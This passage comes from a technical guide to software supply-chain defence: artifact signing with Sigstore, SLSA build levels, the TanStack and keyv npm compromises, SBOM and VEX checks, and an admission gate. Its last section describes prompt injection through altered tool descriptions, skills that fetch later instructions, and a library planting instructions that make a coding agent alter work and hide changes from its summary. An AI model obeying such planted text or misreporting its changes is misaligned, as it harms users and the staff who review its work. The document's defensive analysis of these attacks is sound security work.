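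An artifact is a built piece of software that is ready to run, such as a package or a container image. A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from the artifact's bytes. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size, and changing one byte of the file produces an unrelated digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest identifies the exact bytes. If the shop tests a PDF reader on Monday and records its digest, it can confirm on Friday that it is about to run the same file.

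A digest doesn't show who made the file, so the maker signs the digest with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if the file has changed or if a different private key made the signature.

### Signing and verifying one container image

Suppose the shop packages its harness as a container image. A workflow, which is an automated job on GitHub, builds a new image whenever staff approve a change to the code. The workflow can sign the image with Sigstore, a free open-source project that removes the need to store a signing key. According to Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Threat Model*, signing works like this:

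1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. GitHub gives the workflow an identity token, which records the repository, workflow file and branch.
3. The program sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate that links the key to the workflow's identity, and records the certificate in a public log.
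4. The program signs the image's digest and throws the private key away.
5. It sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can alter or remove entries. Rekor returns a signed timestamp.

Before the image runs, the shop's admission gate makes five checks:

1. The image's digest matches the one in the signature.
2. The signature matches the public key in the certificate.
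3. Fulcio issued the certificate.
4. Rekor has an entry for the signature, with a timestamp from when the certificate was valid.
5. The identity in the certificate, and the service that vouched for it, are the ones the shop expects.

The shop has to supply the expected values for the last check. Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, takes them as settings, as Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* explains. Chainguard, which supplies container images, publishes the values for its public images: GitHub's identity service for workflows, one repository, one release workflow and the main branch. An image from any other branch would fail the check.

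An image can also have a tag, such as "latest", which its publisher can later move to a different image. Sigstore recommends signing the digest instead of the tag, because a developer who signs by tag might sign the wrong image. The shop should deploy images by digest for the same reason.

A successful check shows that the signer authenticated as that workflow at that time, but not that the workflow was free of intruders or that the software is any good. The shop also has to trust Sigstore, because an attacker who controlled Fulcio could issue a certificate for any identity. Those certificates would normally appear in the public log, so the shop should monitor it for unexpected uses of its own identities. Sigstore provides a free tool for this. Signing with a personal account may publish the person's email address in the log.

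### The cost of long-lived signing keys

Traditionally, a developer signs software with the same private key for years. Signing this way requires no outside service, but the key has to stay secret the whole time. Revoking the key can also affect everything signed with it.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) shows how disruptive the exposure of signing certificates can be. In May 2026, malware reached two employees' computers and copied a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories included signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it still had to re-sign all of its applications and ask every macOS user to update. It waited until 12 June to revoke the old macOS certificate because revoking it immediately could have blocked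 new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. In the meantime, it blocked new notarisation, the approval that macOS requires by default, for anything signed with the old certificate.

Sigstore leaves no private key for an attacker to steal after a build finishes. However, an attacker with access to the build while it runs can still sign software, as happened in the attack that reached OpenAI.

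### Attestations and the SLSA levels

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, which it identifies by digest. The usual format comes from the in-toto project. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) lists its three parts as the artifact (called the subject), the type of statement, and the statement itself. A signed envelope contains all three.

Provenance is an attestation of where an artifact was made, from what source and by which build system. For the harness image, it would contain the image's digest, the code's repository and exact revision, the workflow, and the machine service that ran it. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature doesn't show that these claims are true or complete. The reliability of the claims depends on how well the build system resists interference.

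SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that grades this. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | The build system generates provenance, which may be unsigned or incomplete | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong revision | Anyone can easily forge the provenance |
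| Build 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes made after the build | Hostile code inside one build may affect another or reach the signing secret |
| Build 3 | The platform also prevents builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing secret away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build | The source code may be malicious, or the platform may have an unknown flaw |

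Level 1 requires no change to a team's workflow, and Level 2 mainly requires moving to a hosted platform. Level 3 usually requires significant changes to the platform, although SLSA recommends it for most software releases.

The Build track covers how source code becomes a package, but not how the code got into the repository. SLSA's *Source* track, which returned in version 1.2 of the specification, covers that:

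- **Source 1** requires a version control system.
- **Source 2** requires a permanent history, with a signed record of who made each change and when.
- **Source 3** requires the platform to enforce the organisation's own rules continuously. If someone switches a rule off, its record starts again from the next protected change.
- **Source 4** requires two trusted people to agree to every change in its final form.

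Source 4 requires both parties to be human, so if an AI coding agent writes a change, two members of the shop's staff have to review it. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", provided that no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent might technically meet that condition, but the shop shouldn't exempt it, because a prompt injection can change what the agent does without changing its code.

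Neither track covers a supplier that deliberately ships malicious software. A package's level also doesn't apply to the components inside it, so a Level 3 PDF reader could contain a library with no provenance. This is one reason to check its list of components too.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a set of open-source libraries for building websites, which developers download from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, all with cryptographically valid provenance. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records two malicious versions of each package, published a few minutes apart.

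The attacker hadn't stolen an npm password or modified the release workflow. The attack began a day earlier with what looked like a harmless proposed change, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). An automated check ran the stranger's code with the project's own privileges. From there, the attack depended on three kinds of isolation that the build system lacked, as the SLSA project explains:

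- **Separate caches.** Builds shared a store of downloaded packages. The stranger's code altered the store, and a later release build loaded the altered files.
- **No lasting influence.** Because of that store, code from one build could affect the next one, even though the release itself came from unrelated changes that the maintainers had approved.
- **A protected signing identity.** The release build's identity token was in memory that the attacker's code could read. The attacker used the token to publish to npm and to obtain Sigstore certificates.

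The provenance correctly recorded TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, because the build had run there. Nobody could have told the malicious releases from genuine ones from the attestations alone.

The malware ran as soon as someone installed a package. It collected cloud credentials, GitHub logins and other keys, then tried to infect any packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. It also led to a ransom incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment.

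Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes, but TanStack's own systems raised no alert. TanStack has acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests.

TanStack has since turned off its build caches and pinned the third-party steps in its workflows to exact versions. It also stopped using `pull_request_target`, the GitHub trigger that had given the stranger's code its privileges. Masiero notes in *After cyberattacks* that GitHub had warned about this trigger for years. An auditor can search a supplier's public workflows for this trigger in a few minutes.

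### Whether the attack defeated Level 3

Several reports stated that the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeated the claim in a notice about the malware. If the claim were true, the highest level of the Build track would have failed against a real attacker.

The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The project has an interest in defending its specification, but its reply is easy to check. Level 3 requires a platform to prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing the signing secret. TanStack's build system prevented neither, so the attack exploited the lack of protections that Level 3 requires and Level 2 does not.

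The reply is right about the level, but it does little to reassure anyone who had relied on the provenance. The signatures were valid, but a valid signature doesn't show what level the builder has reached. A deployer has to check that separately for each builder it trusts.

A SLSA Level 3 build platform would have stopped the altered cache from reaching the release. SLSA does not cover the setting that gave the stranger's code its privileges, and attackers also use that setting to steal publishing credentials. Someone with a stolen credential could still upload a package without provenance, so a Level 3 builder protects only users who reject such packages.

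On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow to do the build. The project's developers then can't interfere with the signing, but everyone has to trust whoever controls the workflow.

### ChainDrop and malicious source code

Level 3 would not have stopped the ChainDrop worm, which appeared on 4 August 2026. An attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with more than 600 million downloads in the previous month. According to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud*, the attacker put malicious code into the source repository, and the project's own release workflow then built and published it.

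The worm spread further by using stolen npm credentials to infect other packages, more than 400 in all according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found 453 public repositories that matched the worm's pattern for storing stolen data and detected the worm running in 10 environments. All three companies sell security products, and they published their figures early. But Zscaler and Elastic agree that the malicious code was in the source.

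SLSA's method for checking provenance doesn't cover this case. In the threat model of SLSA's *Build* guidance, the attacker can start builds and publish packages but can't write to the source repository. Even a perfectly isolated builder would have turned keyv's malicious source into a malicious package and recorded its origin accurately.

However, a package that the worm infected later and uploaded directly with a stolen npm credential would not have had provenance from the project's release workflow. A user who required that provenance would have rejected the package.

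### Which checks would have helped

The table compares the TanStack releases with the first malicious keyv release.

| Check | TanStack | keyv | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid signature exists | Passed | Passed | Very little |
| Expected repository, workflow and branch | Passed | Passed | An update whenever the supplier reorganises its builds |
| Isolated (Level 3) builder | Would have blocked the altered cache | No help | Usually major changes to the supplier's build platform |
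| Two-person review of source changes | No help, because the attacker's code never entered the main branch | Could have stopped one stolen account from making the change | A second trusted maintainer's time for every change |
| Independent rebuild from source | Would have produced a clean package | No help, because the source was malicious | A second build system, and extra work to make builds exactly repeatable |
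| Alert when a failed run publishes something | Would have fired within minutes | No help if the run succeeded | Very little for the supplier |
| Waiting period before installing new releases | Would have helped | Probably would have helped | Security fixes arrive late too |

The alert would have worked for TanStack only because the malware broke the tests, which made both workflow runs that published malicious packages fail. By then the packages were already on npm. The SLSA project estimates that an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since outsiders found the packages in about 20 minutes, unless an alert would also have made removal much faster. A more careful attacker would have left the tests working and set off no alert. The alert is still worth having because it takes so little effort, but the supplier or the registry has to run it.

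The shop would have more control if it downloaded the PDF reader's source and built it on its own machines, which the supplier's altered cache could not affect. The build should run in a sandbox because it executes the supplier's scripts. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, the shop can also compare its digest with the supplier's. A difference would reveal tampering in one of the two builds. Even if the build is not reproducible, the shop can run its own version.

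For a small business, the waiting period probably gives the most protection for the effort. OpenAI was introducing one when the TanStack attack reached it, but the two affected computers didn't have the setting yet. OpenAI says the updated configuration would have prevented the download. Elastic identified ChainDrop on the day it appeared, so a delay of a few days would probably have been enough to avoid it too. A waiting period only works if somebody else finds the problem in time, so it would not catch malware that stayed hidden for a month.

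Few organisations can verify every attestation for every component themselves. SLSA defines a verification summary, a single signed statement in which a trusted party records the result of checking the evidence. For minor components, the shop could accept summaries from a verifier it trusts, and it could check the harness and the PDF reader itself.

### A verification policy for the shop

Requiring only a valid signature would stop almost no attackers, because anyone with a GitHub account can build a malicious PDF reader and sign it with Sigstore under their own identity. The signature, certificate and log entry would all be genuine. The check can reject this package only if the organisation has specified in advance who should have signed it.

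Checking only the signer's name is still too broad, because a supplier may sign experimental builds as well as releases, or build from an unreviewed copy of the repository. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* recommends comparing the builder, source repository, build type and external parameters with expected values. An unusual parameter could change what the correct source code produces, so the gate should reject any unrecognised parameter.

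The names below are examples, and the seven days are a starting value.

| Item | Harness image, built by the shop | PDF reader, built by a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | `order-agent`, identified by digest | `pdf-reader`, identified by exact version and digest |
| Signer | The shop's release workflow, never a personal account | The release workflow that the supplier has confirmed in writing |
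| Identity provider | GitHub's identity service for workflows | The same |
| Repository | `shop/order-agent` | `supplier/pdf-reader`, with no copies accepted |
| Workflow and branch | `release.yml` on `main` | `release.yml` on `main` |
| Builder | A named Level 3 builder | A named Level 3 builder, or the shop's own rebuild from source |
| Build type and parameters | Only the listed values | Only the listed values |
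| Source changes | Approval by two members of staff | Evidence of two-person review, if the supplier can provide it |
| Minimum age | None | Seven days, unless a named person approves an urgent fix |
| Withdrawn releases | The gate rejects any digest on the shop's blocklist | The same |
| Missing or failed check | The current approved version keeps running | The same |

The policy lists the signer separately from the repository and workflow because many projects may share one signing workflow. Their packages would then all have the same signer identity, and only the provenance would show which project a package came from.

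The blocklist is necessary because a signature stays valid even after someone discovers a flaw in the software. Without the blocklist, an attacker could offer the shop a genuine but vulnerable release from two years ago. If a version that is already running turns out to be malicious, the shop has to stop it at once, even if staff must then handle tickets by hand for a day.

A release like TanStack's would match every name in the supplier's column except the Level 3 builder. If the supplier had no such builder, the shop would have to rely on its own rebuild and the seven-day wait. A release like keyv's could pass even the builder check, so the shop would be left with the wait and any evidence of source review. If the malware still ran, the PDF reader's sandbox, which has no network access or credentials, would limit what it could steal.

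The shop also has to protect the policy file, because an attacker who can change the expected repository listed there can get any software through the gate. Two people should approve each change to the file, and the workflow that builds the harness should not have permission to edit it.

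## Checking the SBOM and joining it to the signature check

The PDF reader's supplier could satisfy every rule in the shop's signing policy and still ship a release with a dangerously outdated library. Signatures and provenance establish where the release came from. An SBOM lists its components so that the admission gate can check them for known flaws, but this check is useful only if the SBOM belongs to the exact file that is about to run.

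### What an SBOM records

An SBOM names each component of a piece of software, gives its version and records which components depend on which others. Indirect dependencies matter as much as direct ones. If the PDF reader uses a font library, and the font library uses a decompression library, a flaw in the decompression library can affect the PDF reader even though the PDF reader's developers never chose it.

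Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, the revised baseline mentioned earlier, advises organisations to accept any widely used format. However, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* that some generators give different results for the same project depending on the format, so the shop should ask each supplier to keep to one format.

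The baseline has 17 fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and dependency relationships. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, signature, date and the tool that made it. The 2021 guidance covered only top-level dependencies, but the new baseline also covers indirect ones at any depth. If a field is blank, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

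Here is part of a CycloneDX SBOM for one release of the PDF reader, which the supplier delivers as a container image. The library `pagefonts` is invented, and the digest is shortened.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-16T09:30:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "post-build" }],
    "component": {
      "type": "container",
      "name": "pdf-reader",
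      "version": "2.4.1",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7be1..." }]
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "library",
    "name": "pagefonts",
    "version": "3.1.0",
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/pagefonts@3.1.0"
  }]
}
```

The `purl`, or package URL, identifies a package by its registry (here PyPI, the main one for Python), name and version. Vulnerability databases accept it as a search term. The version makes a large difference to the result. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, searched one database for version 77.0.3 of the Python package setuptools and found two vulnerabilities. Without the version they found six, because the database returned every flaw recorded for the package.

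### Lists made before, during and after the build

Two accurate SBOMs for the same product can differ because they were made at different stages. CISA's baseline has a field for the stage, called the generation context.

| When | What the generator examines | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the build | Source code and the files that declare its dependencies | Anything the build adds, and exact versions if the files give only ranges |
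| During the build | The components that the build tool fetches and uses | System software that a later packaging step adds |
| After the build | The finished package or image | Code that someone copied in without its package records, or that the build merged into a larger program |

SBOMs made from source are widely used, according to *sbom-unifier* (2026), but they depend heavily on a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) removed the lockfiles from more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects and ran three popular generators on them. Two of the three, Syft and Trivy, produced empty SBOMs. An empty SBOM lists no vulnerable components, so a carelessly written policy would approve it.

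The shop needs a list made from the finished image, because that is what it will run. A build-time list is also useful because it can include libraries that are hard to recognise afterwards.

### Four questions behind "SBOM verification"

A supplier that says it verifies its SBOMs could mean any of several things, so the shop should ask which of these questions the check answers.

| Question | How to check | What could still be wrong |
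|---|---|---|
| Is the document authentic? | Verify the author's signature | The author may have listed the wrong components |
| Does it describe this artifact? | Compare the digest in the signed statement with the image's digest | The list may be incomplete |
| Do the contents meet policy? | Compare the components with the shop's rules and with vulnerability databases | The databases may have no record of a flaw |
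| Is it complete? | Compare it with a second list and with the image itself | Both lists may omit the same component |

The first two checks are cryptographic and have definite results. They work best when the SBOM is inside an attestation, because the signature then covers both the SBOM and the image digest. A separate SBOM file is not linked to the image in this way, even if both are signed.

A signature cannot show that an SBOM is complete. CISA's minimum elements do not cover accuracy or completeness, and CISA suggests using binary analysis tools to look for components that the SBOM omits.

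### How far SBOM generators disagree

SBOM generators often miss a large share of a project's components. The table shows the average share each generator found when researchers compared its output with a reference list.

| Generator | JavaScript | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Not tested |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | 34.1% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | 32.3% |
| GitHub's generator | 86.7%* | Not tested | 57.3% |
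| Microsoft's SBOM Tool | 80.3%* | Not tested | 66.4% |

The Python figures and the two with asterisks come from Bhuiyan and colleagues, who checked 200 projects per language. The rest come from Prado and colleagues, who gave the generators every lockfile in each project.

The JavaScript figures for Syft and Trivy are low partly because both tools often leave out development dependencies, which programmers use to build or test software but which don't run in production. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production dependencies and none of the 4,930 for development. Leaving these out is reasonable for a gate that protects production, although Syft does so for some package managers and not others. A gate that protects the machines that build the software needs to include them, since a malicious development tool can steal credentials there. Prado and colleagues recommend separate lists for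 the two purposes.

Scope doesn't explain all the disagreement between tools. Wang and colleagues generated 55,444 SBOMs with six tools and compared them in pairs. On average, two tools agreed on only 7.8% of packages for C and C++, 10.1% for Python and 12.8% for Java. The averages include pairs that performed very differently. The best pair agreed on 64% of Java packages, while one tool, ScanCode, found none of the known packages in a test set of 100 Python projects. The averages were no better when the researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions. Each tool's new version also agreed with its old one on only about half of the packages, so the shop should pin the version of its generator and test any upgrade before adopting it.

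CISA is more optimistic, and removed the 2021 advice about tolerating mistakes because it says better tools mean recipients can now expect accurate data. The evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least up to October 2025. However, all three studies scanned source repositories, and a generator that examines a finished image will often have more information because the exact versions are already installed.

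Attackers can also exploit these gaps. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes "parser confusion" attacks, which exploit how a generator reads a project's files and could let an attacker manipulate the resulting SBOM.

For the PDF reader, the shop can run its own generator on the finished image and compare the result with the supplier's list. The gate should refuse an SBOM that is empty or has components without versions. It should also send a release to a person if the number of components has fallen by more than, say, 20% since the previous release. To test its generator, the shop can build an image with ten known libraries and count how many the generator finds.

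### Statements about whether a flaw matters

A vulnerable library doesn't always make the product vulnerable. For example, software that used the OpenSSL library only to generate random numbers was safe from Heartbleed, a flaw in another part of OpenSSL. A supplier can report this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, which gives the status of a particular vulnerability in a particular product. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) defines four statuses.

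| Status | Meaning | What the shop's gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The product needs no fix for this flaw | Ignores the flaw if the supplier signed the statement and gave an acceptable reason |
| Affected | The supplier recommends action | Refuses the release unless someone approves an exception |
| Fixed | The listed versions contain a fix | Ignores the flaw if this version is on the list |
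| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | Treats the release as affected |

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) sets out five standard reasons for "not affected":

- The component is not in the product.
- The component is there, but the vulnerable code is not.
- The product never runs the vulnerable code.
- An attacker can't control the vulnerable code.
- The product has built-in protection that nobody can turn off.

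The third reason needs care, because an attacker may be able to divert a program into code it would not normally run. The fifth covers only protections inside the product, so the shop shouldn't count its own sandbox there, though the sandbox may still justify a temporary exception.

These statements are the supplier's claims, and CISA says customers may reject them. A supplier benefits from declaring its product unaffected, so for a serious flaw the shop should ask for the reasoning behind the statement. The PDF reader opens files from strangers, so the claim that "an attacker can't control the code" is hard to believe for any part of it that processes a PDF's contents.

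VEX works best as a separate document, because a supplier's assessment can change while the image and its SBOM stay the same. The OpenVEX format follows this approach and can go inside a signed attestation. CycloneDX has its own VEX format with different status labels, so the gate may have to translate them. A finding with an unrecognised label should stay open, as it does in the vulnerability tracker DefectDojo.

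### The admission gate

The gate can now combine the SBOM with the signature and provenance checks. When someone asks to deploy `pdf-reader:2.4.1`, it takes these steps:

1. **Resolve the name to a digest.** The gate looks up the image that the name currently points to and uses only its digest from then on. If the name covers several images for different processors, the gate selects the one that will run.
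2. **Verify the signer.** The signature must cover that digest and come from the release workflow in the shop's policy.
3. **Verify the provenance.** A signed statement about the same digest must show the expected repository, builder and parameters.
4. **Verify the SBOM attestation.** The expected author must have signed it, and it must name the same digest.
5. **Test the components.** The gate checks that the list has the required fields, then compares it with the shop's list of banned components and with current vulnerability data. It applies any VEX statements and approved exceptions.
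6. **Run the image by digest and store the decision.** The deployment system receives the digest, never the name.

The gate blocks the release if any step fails or any document is missing. A reasonable starting rule for step 5 is to reject any component with a flaw that is critical or that attackers are already exploiting. Staff can handle less serious findings within 30 days.

The first and last steps prevent someone from swapping the image after the gate checks it. If the gate and the deployment system both looked up `pdf-reader:2.4.1` by name, someone could point that name at a different image between the two lookups.

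*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) recommends rechecking an authorisation immediately before it takes effect, since a valid approval may refer to an older artifact or policy. If the shop approves a release on Friday and deploys it on Monday, a new advisory may have appeared in between. Repeating step 5 just before deployment would catch it.

Koch also proposes a receipt for every decision. For the shop, it should contain the image's digest, the digests of the SBOM and other evidence, the version of the policy, the date of the vulnerability data, any exceptions, and the reason for the result. An auditor can then see why the gate approved a release that later turned out to be vulnerable. The design is a proposal with a reference implementation, and Koch does not claim that it has proved better in production.

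### Four releases of the PDF reader

| Release | Signer and provenance | SBOM names this digest | Listed components | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Run |
| Signed, with a vulnerable library | Pass | Pass | Fail | Refuse |
| Clean SBOM, nothing signed | Fail | Not provable | Pass | Refuse |
| SBOM for a different digest | Pass | Fail | Pass | Refuse |

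The image passes both checks. The supplier's workflow built and signed it, and the attached SBOM names its digest and lists no component with a serious known flaw. Approval needs both checks because the signature and provenance show who built the image, while the SBOM shows which components to check for known flaws. Even together, they would not reveal new malicious code in the supplier's source, as in the keyv attack.

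The image contains `pagefonts` 3.1.0, and according to a recent advisory, a malicious font can make this version run an attacker's code. The image is signed and the supplier did build it, so a gate that checked only signatures and provenance would let it run. The component test blocks it. The supplier has published no VEX statement, and the shop would have good reason to doubt one that declared the reader unaffected, because customers' PDFs can contain fonts.

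Suppose someone uploads an unsigned image with an unsigned SBOM that lists up-to-date libraries and the image's correct digest. A vulnerability scanner that read only the SBOM would find nothing wrong, but anyone can write such a list and paste in a digest. The gate refuses the release at step 2 without reading the SBOM.

The supplier's build system could attach the SBOM from version 2.4.0 to version 2.4.1 by mistake. Separate checks would pass, because the image and the SBOM both have valid signatures and every listed component is safe. However, the SBOM would omit `pagefonts`, which was added in version 2.4.1. Only comparing the digest in the SBOM with the image's digest would reveal the error. An attacker could make the same substitution using a genuine SBOM from an earlier release.

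### Finding affected deployments after a new advisory

An image that passed on Monday can become a known risk on Tuesday without changing at all. The shop can search its stored SBOMs when this happens, instead of opening every image again:

1. The advisory gives a component and a range of affected versions, for instance `pagefonts` before 3.1.2.
2. The shop searches its SBOMs for that component and gets the digests of the images that contain it.
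3. The deployment records show where each of those images is running.
4. Staff check for VEX statements, then update, isolate or stop each affected image.
5. The gate adds the digests to its blocklist, so that nobody deploys them again.

The search might find the PDF reader and an invoice archiver that a former employee set up two years ago, and the forgotten program is often the more valuable discovery. The search has to cover every image still in use, so the shop should keep each SBOM for at least as long as its image can run.

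A search with no results is much weaker evidence than a match, because the library may be missing from the SBOM or appear under another name. Prado and colleagues found a project in which two generators recorded a package under its local alias and a third used its real name. Public vulnerability databases also often contain incomplete or incorrect information, according to *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025).

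Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, show how much the choice of scanner can matter. They ran seven scanners on the same 48 container images, and the totals ranged from 191 vulnerabilities to 18,680. The two most similar scanners, Trivy and Grype, shared about 69% of their combined findings. The disagreement was most strongly linked to differences between the databases the scanners used. Some scanners even gave different results for an image and for an SBOM they had made from it. The study measured agreement, so it can't show which scanner was right. Given these differences, the shop would be wise to scan the image as well as the SBOM and to use more than one database.

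These checks don't find malware that nobody has reported. An SBOM lists names and versions, and the malicious TanStack packages had genuine names and ordinary-looking version numbers. There was no advisory to match until someone reported them. The malicious release of postmark-mcp is even harder to detect, because a developer can add code that steals email without adding any component. Its SBOM could have differed from the previous one only in the version number and hash. Once researchers identify a malicious release, however, the same search can quickly find every image that contains it.

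### Emergency exceptions

Refusing a release is sometimes riskier than accepting it. Suppose the shop is running version 2.4.0 of the PDF reader, which has a flaw that attackers are exploiting. Version 2.4.1 fixes that flaw but includes a different library with a critical flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. The gate's rule would block 2.4.1 and leave the more dangerous version in place.

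The shop therefore needs a way to override the gate that doesn't switch it off. Koch recommends exceptions with an exact scope and a time limit. For this release, the record could contain:

- the digest of version 2.4.1 and the identifier of the one flaw the shop is accepting
- the reason, and a comparison with the risk of keeping 2.4.0
- the controls that limit the damage, here a microVM with no network access or credentials
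- the names of two people who approved it, neither of whom requested it
- an expiry date three days away, and what happens then

When the exception expires, the gate should alert staff and stop the PDF reader unless two people approve an extension. If the reader is stopped, customers' attachments would wait until staff could read them. An exception that renewed automatically would in effect be a permanent change in policy.

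The policy should allow no exception when the signer is wrong or the SBOM belongs to another image, because the approvers don't know what they are accepting. A missing SBOM is easier to deal with, because the shop can make one from the finished image in a few minutes and sign it under its own name. The policy has to allow this in advance and require a record that the supplier didn't write the SBOM.

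### Sharing an SBOM that the supplier wants to keep private

A supplier may refuse to share its SBOM. *TrustBOM* (Nguyen, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) explains that a list of components can reveal business plans. For instance, a new machine-learning library may hint at an unannounced feature. The list can also help attackers find products with a vulnerable component before the supplier has fixed them.

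The simplest solution is to restrict who can read the SBOM. CISA accepts access controls as long as authorised customers can load the data into their security tools. It also allows a customer to treat an SBOM as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential information. The shop could sign a confidentiality agreement and keep the SBOM where the gate and named staff can read it but the agent can't. Before signing an attestation that contains a private SBOM, the shop should check whether the signing tool will copy the contents to a public log.

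Suppliers can use cryptography to reveal less of an SBOM. A system called Petra encrypts the sensitive parts and gives keys to approved readers. TrustBOM uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a supplier prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. When the supplier builds the software, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its component list, similar to a digest. A customer can later ask for proof that a particular component is not on the list, and each proof takes about 0.9 seconds to generate. *VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) describes a related system that can prove that every hidden component came from an official registry and meets a policy.

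Proofs of absence have practical weaknesses. TrustBOM searches for exact package URLs, so if a flaw affected 40 versions of `pagefonts`, the shop would need 40 checks, or about 36 seconds of computation. That is manageable, but the checks would miss a component listed under an unexpected name. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the supplier's build system lists the software's components correctly, and they rely on periodic audits to confirm this. Every proof would report a component missing from the list as absent, even if the software contained it. For a small shop with one important supplier, a contract and an ordinary SBOM are a better use of time.

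### Whether SBOMs are worth the effort

Critics can reasonably argue that SBOMs produce more paperwork than security. All six tools in the study by Wang and colleagues filled in every field their format makes mandatory, but they often left out suppliers and licences. CycloneDX has only two mandatory fields, the name of the format and its version, so a file that lists no components can meet its minimum. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusion of completeness". The shop can avoid part of the problem by testing for CISA's fields instead of accepting any valid file. It will still have to tolerate some gaps, because none of the three generators that Prado and colleagues tested filled in the supplier's name for any component.

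Another objection is that poor SBOMs and inconsistent scanners produce false alarms, which staff learn to ignore. VEX can reduce these alarms, but only if suppliers write VEX statements and keep them truthful. A gate that stops only critical and actively exploited flaws probably helps more, because staff will have fewer alarms to investigate and each one will be more likely to matter.

The low agreement between generators matters most when organisations exchange SBOMs and combine the results. It matters less to a team that runs one generator on its own finished images and has measured what the generator misses. That team can act on a match, since a false one wastes only an hour or so. It should be much more cautious about relying on a clean result, so the PDF reader needs its sandbox even when the SBOM check finds no known flaws.

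## Vetting the agent's tools, skills and models

The admission gate doesn't check the PDF reader's description, which is given to the model, although editing that description can change how the agent behaves. Agents can also rely on remote tools and hosted models, which can't go through the gate because the shop never receives them as files.

### What ordinary package checks miss

The harness puts each tool's description in the model's input, where the model may follow it as an instruction. Hao and Tan (2026) tested this in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, using email, document and cryptocurrency workflows with deliberately weak tool servers. Altered descriptions or parameters led to a leak or an unauthorised action in 22.6% of runs. The four models tested were from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, so current models would probably do better. A scanner that looks for malicious code wouldn't help against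 these attacks, because the altered description is ordinary text.

An agent also uses its user's permissions to carry out a skill's instructions. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) points out that a skill may tell the agent to fetch the rest of its instructions from a web address. The publisher can then change those instructions after a reviewer has approved the harmless file.

Malicious code can also plant instructions for an agent. NVIDIA's red team showed that a compromised library could write an instruction file that OpenAI's Codex reads, and use it to alter the agent's work and keep the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk a compromised library already poses. That is fair, since the library could already run code on the same machine. But because a coding agent's summary can omit changes, staff shouldn't rely on it when they review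 the agent's work.

### Malicious servers and skills found in 2025 and 2026

The harmful release of the postmark-mcp package, mentioned earlier, appeared on 17 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Koi Security, which discovered it, found that the publisher had copied the code of the email service Postmark and added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. Postmark says it had never published its MCP server on npm, so a developer who checked with the company could have rejected the package from its first release.

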